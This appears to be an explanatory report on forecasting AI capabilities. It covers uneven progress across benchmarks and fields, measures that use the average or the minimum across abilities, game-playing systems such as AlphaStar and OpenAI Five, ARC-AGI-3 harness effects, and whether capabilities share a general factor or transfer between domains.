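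Success rates varied by field, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Mertens and colleagues estimate that success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If every field improved at that pace, legal work would reach a given success rate about two years after maintenance work did.

The quality threshold matters even more. Workers rated 60% of the outputs usable without edits, but only 27% of all outputs better than an average worker's. The study also covers only tasks that GPT-4 had classified as suitable for AI help, so it leaves out physical work and other tasks on which AI might lag furthest.

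### From launch to expert level on hard benchmarks

Another way to compare fields is to measure the time from a benchmark's launch until AI matches human experts on it or saturates it. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews published results of this kind. Where AI overtook experts, it often went from well below their level to at or above it in one to two years.

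When GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, appeared in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, a Google DeepMind model reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

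According to a Stanford University index cited by Margondai and colleagues, leading models matched or exceeded people on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics by 2026, while robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Leading systems scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, when it was released in 2025, and they were still far below people at the end of that year.

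The one-to-two-year average includes only the benchmarks on which AI has already caught up. Most of these benchmarks are less than five years old, so a field where catching up takes ten years can't yet appear in the average. A forecaster who applied that figure to a capability AI still lacks would probably expect it too soon.

Even for a single capability, whether AI has reached a given level can depend on the test conditions. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. A forecaster could have concluded that AI had overtaken experts at this work or that it was well behind, depending on the time limit.

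Percentages from different benchmarks aren't on the same scale, so they can't show directly which field is further ahead. Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four choices per question, but 0.1% on the AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Mistakes in the answer key can also keep a perfect model below 100%.

A benchmark score also depends on how the designers choose the questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The organisers had tried every question on leading AI models and rejected those the models could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). The robots scored a similar 12% on household tasks, but those were chores that most adults can do, not questions selected to be hard for AI.

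Combining many benchmarks in an index doesn't fully solve this. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a step on the ECI depends on the shape of the curve that Epoch assumes. With a different curve, the step from 150 to 165 might no longer equal the step from 165 to 180.

Arrival dates avoid part of the problem. Stretching or squeezing a scale without reordering the scores moves the threshold too, so the same model is still the first to pass it. But it is still hard to choose thresholds that represent the same level in two fields. Researchers often use human experts as the standard, but an expert is easier to define for a mathematics contest than for running a household.

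### The jagged profile

These differences give AI systems what researchers call a jagged profile, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the whole profile. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divides this into ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points out of 100.

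| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

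The total more than doubled in about two and a half years. Scores reached full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and rose from 0 to 7 in reasoning, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. Both models scored 0 on one of those three, long-term memory storage, by which Hendrycks and colleagues mean the ability to keep learning from new experience.

The scores are more than a year old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so the table can't show how uneven the newest models are.

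Some of the zeros also have simple explanations. GPT-4 scored 0 on auditory processing because it couldn't process sound, and adding sound to a later model raised the score to 6. A forecaster who drew a trend line through such scores would partly be extrapolating developers' decisions about which features to build.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to work around a weakness. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts. This helps for a few hours, but over weeks it takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable. Forecasters who count this workaround as memory may conclude that models already have enough of it for short projects, while those who don't would conclude that GPT-5 had made no progress towards it.

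### Average against minimum

The total of the ten scores is effectively an average, so it can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory would be severely limited even if it scored 90% in total. They recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 on eight abilities, 60 on a ninth and 10 on a tenth. Its average score is 79 and its minimum, the score on its weakest ability, is 10. If the two weak abilities each gain 10 points a year and the others stay the same, the average reaches 80 after six months, but the minimum takes seven years to reach 80.

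Whether to use the average or the minimum across abilities depends on the target. If someone wants a system that can answer a wide range of questions, strengths in some subjects can make up for gaps in others, so an average is reasonable. If a job requires every ability, a system can't do it until the last ability reaches the required level, so the minimum determines the date. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal with its own list of ten abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) treat a system as matching typical human thinking only if it beats at least half of a sample of adults on each of the ten.

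Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that covers the range between the two:

generalised mean = (average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and the result approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. For the invented system above, the result falls from 79 at p = 1 to 69 as p approaches 0 and 49 at p = −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. On that measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, far below their ordinary averages.

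The 24% is less reliable than it looks. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies all the scores together before taking a root, so a single zero should make the result zero. Fourati gets 16% for GPT-5 at p = 0 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. If that number were a million times smaller, the 16% would fall to about 4%. The formula is more informative when every ability has a score above zero.

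### Tasks that are easy to check

Much of the unevenness seems to depend on how easily someone can tell whether the work is right. A computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds, but judging a business strategy may take years. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considers software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It tentatively puts the 50% time horizon on such tasks, as of March 2026, at between one month and several years.

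That is about 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's tasks. The author had expected about a fourfold gap. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon seemed to be a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

If horizons double every four months, a 20-fold difference corresponds to about 17 months, and a further factor of two or three adds four to six months. Two capabilities that people both call "software engineering" could therefore arrive nearly two years apart. The author thinks progress on the easily checked tasks has been speeding up, so the gap may be growing.

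Easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that pass. The model can also check its own work during a task, by writing tests, finding what fails and trying again, so an early mistake need not ruin the result. The author suspects that the model's own checking matters more, because tasks that only developers can check seem much closer in difficulty to tasks that are hard to check than to tasks that are easy to check.

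The author also ran AI agents on large projects. On two software projects that were easy to check, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a difficult AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. The author thinks this judgment is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks. These are one person's estimates from a handful of projects, and the horizons would be much shorter at a 90% success rate.

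Other evidence supports the same conclusion. METR reports that AI agents do much worse when people judge the overall quality of their work than when an automatic test scores it. In some sciences, even the developers can't quickly check an AI's work. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that showing a new drug works can take months or years in the laboratory.

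The office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied are a partial counterexample. Most have no automatic test, yet the success rate on tasks that take about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over 70% between spring 2024 and summer 2025. Slow checking evidently doesn't prevent progress. But a worker reading a finished document can miss an error that only shows up later, so the success rates may be too high for work where such errors matter.

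### Do gaps close once developers aim at them?

Some researchers reply that today's gaps are weak evidence about future dates because developers can close them when they try. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue this in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* about the ten abilities, which Khoja helped define. They judge that almost all the missing pieces need only ordinary research and engineering, rather than a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models or a shift as large as the one that produced modern language models.

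Their best evidence comes from vision. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people averaged 88.9%. On a test of keeping track of a physical space, the two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%.

They argue that sound lagged mainly because the largest companies gave it low priority. Sesame AI, a startup that builds voice companions, had better voice models than any of those companies. If low priority was the main cause, when AI matches humans at processing sound depends largely on when a large company decides to work on it. Two capabilities could then arrive years apart even if they were equally difficult.

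Driving is strong evidence against the reply. Companies have worked directly on it for many years, and Waymo was claiming thousands of miles between human interventions as early as 2017. Yet driving had the slowest growth of any field in METR's comparison. METR also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make gaps seem to close faster than they usually do. Developers also need to measure a skill to target it effectively, and good judgment is much harder to measure than spatial reasoning.

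Khoja and Hiscott make an exception for long-term memory. They think lasting learning from experience needs a breakthrough, though probably not a complete change of approach, and call it the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. The rise in the total from 27 to 57 is little help in predicting when that breakthrough might come, since none of the 30 points came from long-term memory.

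## Do planning, state estimation, coordination and the handling of many possible actions appear together?

In strategy games such as StarCraft, each player commands many units and sees only part of the map. Playing well seems to take planning, state estimation, coordination and a way to handle a huge number of possible actions. AI systems reached a very high level at these games in 2019. That doesn't show that the four capabilities arrived together, because developers built some of them into the systems by hand, and the systems may have won without others.

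### Why hard tasks need all four

Suppose an agent, meaning a system that acts to reach a goal, defends a base with two entrances. An enemy army is approaching one of them, and the agent can't see which. State estimation means working out the current situation from incomplete observations, here the army's position. Planning means choosing actions for their later consequences. The agent has ten units, and coordination means making their actions fit together.

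If the army is equally likely to be at either entrance, an agent that picks one to defend will be right half the time. Now suppose it first sends a scout to the north entrance. The scout spots an army there 80% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If the scout sees nothing, the probability that the army is in the north falls to one in six:

P(north | nothing seen) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6

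The agent should then defend the south. By following the scout's report, it will defend the correct entrance 90% of the time. The best plan depends on the agent's belief about the army, and the agent improved that belief by planning to send a scout. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), a paper on AI agents that explore unfamiliar games, credits Kaelbling and colleagues with the formal foundation for such problems.

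The number of possible actions is another difficulty. If each of the ten units can take any of 20 actions, there are 20^10, or about 10^13, joint actions at every step. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need almost three hours to look one step ahead and more than three billion years to look two steps ahead.

The agent therefore needs action-space compression, which reduces a large set of possible actions to a few useful choices. It could let each unit choose separately, which leaves only 200 options to compare, but then all ten units might go to the same entrance. It could instead form two squads and give each one of five orders, which leaves 25 joint actions per step. A computer can easily check the roughly ten million five-step sequences. But if none of the orders lets a single unit leave its squad to scout, the agent loses its best way of finding the army. A poor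 choice of compression can therefore harm both state estimation and the plan that depends on it.

### How AlphaStar divided the problem

AlphaStar, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported about 10^26 possible choices at each step. The final version of AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

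AlphaStar handled the 10^26 choices by making each one in parts. Its network picked what kind of action to take, which units should carry it out, where to direct it, and when to look and act next. To see why this helps, imagine an action with three parts and 100 options for each. There are a million combinations, but a network that picks one part at a time only has to compare 300 options. It can still produce any of the million combinations, because each pick takes account of the earlier ones:

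P(what, who, where) = P(what) × P(who | what) × P(where | what, who)

AlphaStar's network handled hidden information with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information from one step to the next. This meant an enemy unit seen minutes earlier could affect a later decision. A single network commanded the whole army, so AlphaStar didn't need to coordinate separate agents.

The network first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. It then played for 44 days against a league of other versions of itself, with a reward for winning. Neither stage trained planning, memory or coordination separately.

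However, AlphaStar learned to play with hidden information by training with help it didn't have in real matches. During training, the part of the system that predicted who would win also received the opponent's observations. In an experiment against fixed opponents, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of their games, compared with 22% without it.

Much of its strategy also came from people. In a simplified version of the training, an agent that never used human games reached a rating of 149, while one that made full use of them reached 1,540. On the same scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418. Longer training might have narrowed the gap between the two agents, but in this experiment the learning method found few good strategies without human games.

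### OpenAI Five and the defogger

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes, and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it coordinated its heroes differently from AlphaStar, using five copies of one network, each with its own memory, to control one hero each.

At a typical step, each copy chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. Together the five copies had between 3 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^24 joint actions, but no part of the system had to compare them. The heroes still worked together well, partly because all five copies had learned the same behaviour and received almost the same observations, since teammates in Dota 2 share what they see. Agents with different training and different observations would probably find coordination harder.

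OpenAI also opened the system to the public for four days, and it lost 42 of 7,257 games. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but its win rate without those was still about 99%. However, the developers had simplified the problem. The system supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules controlled some choices, such as the order in which heroes bought items.

Berner and colleagues varied the demand for planning separately by continuing to train an already trained agent with rewards that counted further into the future, up to 6 to 12 minutes of game time. The retrained agent won more often against the original. Planning further ahead seems to have improved play without any new method for memory, coordination or choosing actions.

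State estimation can also be a separate piece of software. In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) built a "defogger" for StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. They trained a network on tens of thousands of human games to predict which enemy units were hidden and roughly where they were. They then gave the predictions to an existing bot without changing its hand-written rules.

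The table shows the bot's win rate when different parts of it used the extra information. Normally it won 61% of its games.

| Information | Only for choosing what to build | Only for battle tactics | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defogger's estimate of the present | 62% | 57% | 59% |
| Defogger's prediction 5 seconds ahead | 66% | 61% | 61% |
| Defogger's prediction 30 seconds ahead | 59% | 50% | 49% |
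| The true positions of all units | 66% | 57% | 72% |

When the bot used the five-second prediction to decide what to build, it did as well as it did with perfect information. The bot played 1,820 games in each setting, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 61% to 66%.

But the same prediction did not improve the bot's tactics, and even perfect information made the bot worse when only the tactical rules used it. Synnaeve and colleagues point out that the rules had been tuned for normal vision. They also suggest that changing estimates made the army attack and then retreat, losing units each time. Better state estimation therefore helped only when the rest of the system could use it. A forecaster who looked only at the win rate for tactics could have missed an advance in state estimation.

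### Did AlphaStar win without planning?

The dispute over AlphaStar began with an early version that beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), lists long-term planning, hidden information and a large action space among the game's challenges. DeepMind credited the wins to better strategic decisions, large and small, rather than to speed. If that is right, one training method produced several capabilities together.

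Many observers thought AlphaStar won by controlling its units faster than a person could. Korzekwa (2019) largely agreed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, after comparing the matches with games between professionals. In combat, the human players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, measured over five seconds. AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in every win against MaNa, without the wasted clicks that raise human counts. It also saw all the visible parts of the map at once, while people have to move a camera.

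In January 2019, MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to use the game's camera. According to Korzekwa, MaNa found a way to exploit its obvious failure to manage its units sensibly. This version had trained for only seven days, so we can't tell from the loss how much the camera mattered.

Speed is a weaker explanation for the final version, which played anonymously on the game's public ranking system later that year. It had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 per minute. TLO, by then a member of the research team, said that its control no longer felt superhuman. Vinyals and colleagues tried other speed limits in their simplified training. Halving the limit lowered the agent's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. These ratings come from games against other AI agents, but they suggest that the training didn't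 depend on extreme speed.

A second criticism applies to the final version as well. The LessWrong essay *AlphaStar* argues that the system "doesn't really do the 'strategy' part of real-time strategy". Its author watched many of the public games and saw a few solid opening strategies, carried out superbly but with little response to the opponent. In one game, AlphaStar trapped its own new units by surrounding them with factories. It could have lifted the factories out of the way, but it destroyed one and then began to rebuild it before the units had left.

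According to the essay, AlphaStar never reasoned "if I did X then they could do Y". During training, agents that did X lost to agents that did Y, and versions with a better response replaced them. The final system could therefore behave as though it had thought ahead, but only in situations covered in training.

Vinyals and colleagues' account of the method fits part of this explanation. AlphaStar had no model of the game for simulating future moves, and its network chose each action directly from what it had seen so far. Its poor results when trained without human games also suggest that it didn't work out good strategies from first principles. But a network can learn to anticipate consequences without an explicit search, and the mistakes described in the essay don't rule that out, since people who understand cause and effect also make foolish moves.

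The ranking results also count against one of the essay's claims about how AlphaStar played StarCraft II's three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg. The essay says that AlphaStar's Zerg version attacked early and predictably, so its Protoss and Terran versions never practised against a good Zerg player and were weaker against human Zerg players than against the other races. But the Protoss version won 10 of its 12 games against Zerg, and its estimated rating in those games was slightly higher than in its games against Protoss. The Terran version did about as well against Zerg as against Protoss, and better against Terran. The Zerg version had the lowest rating of the three, which fits the essay's argument. Each of these comparisons rests on only a few games.

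MuZero, which DeepMind also introduced in 2019, planned much more explicitly. It learned a model to predict the results of its moves and used it to search through possible sequences of moves before acting. It played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without being given the rules to use in its search. But both players in these games see the whole board and make one move at a time, so MuZero didn't have to find hidden armies or coordinate many units moving at once.

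| System | State estimation | Planning | Coordination | Many actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Learned memory | No search during play | One network for all units | Chose each action in parts |
| OpenAI Five | Separate memory for each hero | No search during play | Five copies of one network | One choice per hero; some choices scripted |
| Bot with defogger | Separate learned module | Hand-written rules | Hand-written rules | Hand-written rules |
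| MuZero in board games | Nothing on the board is hidden | Search in a learned model | One move at a time | Search favoured promising moves |

AlphaStar handled hidden information and an enormous action space without explicit search, while MuZero searched ahead in games that had neither hidden information nor so many possible actions. Developers could evidently make major progress on one part of the problem without solving the others, but neither system shows how hard it would have been to combine these capabilities.

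### Success at a task and possession of a skill

A reusable skill should still work when the task changes, but DeepMind hardly tested this with AlphaStar. The makers of StarCraft II changed the set of maps a few weeks before the public games, and the researchers chose not to retrain AlphaStar, so it played only on the four maps that remained from the earlier set. The results show that it could estimate hidden positions and direct an army well enough to win on familiar maps, but not whether it could do either on a new one.

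OpenAI Five gives slightly more evidence of reuse. Berner and colleagues changed the network or the game more than twenty times in ten months, and each time they carried over what the system had learned. Much of the old skill must have remained useful, because this saved a great deal of training. But the system kept training after each change, and it only played versions of the same game.

Researchers can test which capabilities a system has by changing one demand at a time, for example by revealing the hidden units, reducing an army to one unit, or replacing thousands of possible actions with a short menu. If revealing the hidden units greatly improves the results, poor state estimation was probably holding the system back. But a system may need time to learn how to use the extra help, as the defogger experiment showed. Whether training on games improves skills outside games is a separate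 question.

### Language models in unfamiliar games

General-purpose language models provide a better test of reusable skills because they can attempt games that their developers never prepared them for. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of small, original video games for this purpose. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, without instructions, has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

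The foundation lists four abilities that the games require: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Modelling is close to state estimation, although the player mainly has to discover how the game works. The benchmark doesn't test coordination between several agents. It also does little to test the handling of many possible actions, since the designers deliberately limited the controls to six keys and a click on the grid.

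When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI model scored 0.50%. Models were by then good at the foundation's older puzzles, which show a few worked examples and ask for one answer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, reports the same gap in an early version of the games. It concludes that even systems that did well on the fixed puzzles couldn't learn on their own as people do. Models could reason about a puzzle laid out in full well before they could explore an unfamiliar game.

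The scoring makes the gap look larger, because it punishes wasted moves heavily. For each completed level, up to a cap,

level score = (actions a good human player needs / actions the AI takes)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A system can therefore score very low because it finishes some levels inefficiently, as well as because it can't finish them.

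By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the benchmark's standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. We can't tell from the total whether the four abilities improved together, because improving only one could raise the score as much as improving all four. Suppose, ignoring efficiency, that a model completes a game only if all four work, and that they succeed or fail independently. If the success rate of each rises from 30% to 89%, the overall score rises from 0.8% to 63%. The score rises almost identically, from 0.9% to 63%, if three abilities stay at 97% and the fourth rises from 1% to 69%.

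### How much of the state tracking came from outside the model?

Experiments with different harnesses help separate the two cases. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores information between turns and carries out its actions. In an early test of a harness built by outside researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that the model could see the games well enough, and that hand-made strategies for some games don't carry over to others.

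ARC Prize tested Astra with two more general harnesses. The standard one let the model carry forward only the notes it saved. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's reasoning between turns and condensed long histories so that the model could reuse earlier work. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Sol solved all six levels of one game with preserved reasoning and condensed histories, whereas no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness.

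These features store information, which is only part of state estimation. According to ARC Prize, the adapter doesn't give the model the rules of a game or hints about where to move. Astra still had to interpret what it saw, which it did by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules with its own shorthand. The adapter made Astra much less likely to lose that work. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which predates the benchmark's release, listed memory among the new capabilities the games would require, so the adapter helped with part of what the designers wanted to test.

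The 37-point gap doesn't mean the adapter supplied 37% of Astra's ability. The formula squares efficiency, so a model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human standard would also score 62.7%. Some of the gap could come from the model rediscovering facts it hadn't written down, and some from levels it never finished.

More reasoning didn't make up for lost information. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Astra seems to have had more trouble keeping track of earlier discoveries than planning its next move.

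The model itself had also improved a lot. TNW reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness, compared with Astra's 62.7%, so better external storage can't explain most of the gap. Astra must be better at keeping useful notes, understanding the games, or both.

A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the capability must belong to the model alone or to the whole system. With a threshold of 95% on this benchmark, the capability had arrived by September 2026 if the adapter counts as part of the system, but not if the model must also choose what to write down and keep.

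## Do capabilities share one underlying ability, or do developers improve many separately?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce this correlation. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities, and scores still rise together.

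### Why scores look the same in both worlds

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that roughly two dimensions capture the main variation in a large public table of benchmark scores. This finding fits both the deep world and the contingent world, because both can produce the same scores. Suppose a developer tests its models on ten skills. In the deep world, it raises the shared ability, and all ten scores go up by 10 points a year. The same thing happens in the contingent world if it runs ten separate projects that each raise one score by 10 points a year. The two tables of scores are identical, so any statistic calculated from them is identical too.

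In the deep world, an eleventh skill that nobody trains for would also improve by 10 points a year, but in the contingent world it wouldn't improve at all. If a developer could afford only five of its ten projects, the other five scores would stop rising in the contingent world, while in the deep world growth in all ten scores would slow equally.

Epoch AI sees precedents for both views. AlphaGo could play only Go, as the contingent view would predict. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text began to beat systems built for particular language tasks, which fits the deep view much better. Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent view because of "Claudiness", the pattern that separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

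The obvious test is whether a benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with the general factor. Epoch points out that outsiders can't easily run this test, because they don't know what the models were trained on and so can't tell what is unusual for them. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make the well-known benchmarks a biased sample.

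### Three theories of human intelligence

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human mental abilities share one underlying cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes the general factor as a statistical summary, which few dispute, from the claim that one mental capacity causes the correlations. Spearman made the causal claim and thought of the capacity as a kind of mental energy.

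Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose people have 1,000 elementary skills that vary independently, so someone who is good at one is no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on a random 60% of them, and the score is the sum of the test-taker's levels on those 600 skills. Any two tests will share about 360 skills, because about 60% of the skills in the first test also appear in the second.

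If each skill has a variance of 1, each test score has a variance of 600. Only the shared skills make the two scores vary together, so their covariance (the average product of their distances from the mean) is 360. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

r = 360 / (√600 × √600) = 0.6

The correlation between two tests doesn't depend on the number of skills. If there are N skills and each test uses a fraction p of them, the covariance is N × p² and the variance is N × p, so the correlation is p. With twelve such tests and p of about 0.6, the first principal component would account for 63% of the variance, close to the 66% that Ilić and Gignac reported for the general factor in their twelve tests of language models.

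Thomson's explanation works only if each test uses a large share of all the skills. If one test uses a fraction p of the skills and another uses a fraction q, their correlation is √(p × q). A test that uses 90% of the skills and one that uses 10% would correlate at only 0.3. Correlations above 0.7 between mathematics and reading would mean that both use most of the same elementary skills, so the two abilities would not be completely independent.

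In a third theory, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out separate but help each other grow. A child who reads well can learn more mathematics from books, for example. In a simple version, each of two abilities equals its own independent part plus some fraction c of the other ability. Solving the two equations gives

r = 2c / (1 + c²)

If c is one third, the correlation is again 0.6.

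### Shared inputs

AI developers use computing power, data, algorithms and skilled staff to improve many capabilities at once, which makes those capabilities correlate whether or not they share an underlying ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, which could also make their scores correlate. Developers' efforts to do well on popular benchmarks may add to the correlation. The paper also cites the view of François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, that developers can increase a model's skill with enough training data without giving it any general capacity to reason.

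Suppose several developers divide their budgets between mathematics and coding, and each skill improves only with the money spent on it. Every developer spends half its budget on each, except that some shift money towards mathematics and others towards coding. If half-budgets have a standard deviation of $20 million across developers, and the shifts have a standard deviation of $10 million and are unrelated to budget, the correlation between the two skills is

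r = (20² − 10²) / (20² + 10²) = 0.6

Richer developers have models that are better at both mathematics and coding. If all developers had the same budget, the correlation between the two abilities would be −1, because every dollar spent on mathematics would be taken from coding.

Other inputs can improve mathematics and coding at the same time, such as a better training algorithm or a larger collection of text that covers both. These inputs could keep capabilities correlated even among developers with the same budget.

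All four explanations can therefore produce a correlation of 0.6, but they predict different results when a developer trains a model on mathematics alone.

| Explanation | Source of the correlation | Change in coding if training raises mathematics by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | It accounts for 60% of the variation in each skill | Rises by 10, if the training raised the general ability |
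| Overlapping elementary skills | Each test uses 60% of the skills | Rises by about 6, if all the mathematics skills improved equally |
| Mutual reinforcement | Each ability adds a third of its level to the other | Rises by about 3 |
| Shared budget | Budgets vary more than priorities | None, or a fall if the money came from coding |

Researchers have run this kind of experiment many times since 2025. They call an improvement at one task caused by training on another *transfer*.

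### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other fields. The best predictor of transfer was the training method. Gains transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

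Huan and colleagues then trained the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, both ways on the same mathematics problems. For the imitation version, a larger model generated the solutions, and they kept only those with correct final answers. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
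| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The two versions differ by only 4 points in mathematics, but by 19 points in programming and 32 points on tasks that need little reasoning. A high mathematics score is therefore weak evidence about a model's other skills unless we know how its developers trained it. Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes the model's internal workings less and so preserves more of its existing abilities.

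The size of the transfer is less certain. The researchers measure it by dividing the average percentage improvement on other tests by the average percentage improvement in mathematics. For the reinforcement-trained model, they report an index of about 80 out of 100 on other reasoning tasks. Nearly all of that comes from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start. Without that test, the index falls to about 15. Training by imitation raised the planning score just as much but made programming worse, so the original model may have failed at planning partly because it didn't answer in the required format.

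### Six domains compared

Cheng, Hao and colleagues covered more domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Their dataset, Guru, has problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They used reinforcement learning to train two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested the trained models on all six domains. They found much the same pattern at both sizes.

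The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they were trained on other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they were trained on problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues think almost any training in reasoning helped the models use the large amount of mathematics, code and science from their original training, which had included far fewer logic puzzles and tables.

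Even in the first group, transfer mainly helped with easier tests. Scores on the AIME mathematics contest and on a set of difficult programming problems rose much less than scores on simpler tests of the same subjects. Training on other domains made almost no difference to scores on the ARC puzzles, which were hard for the original models.

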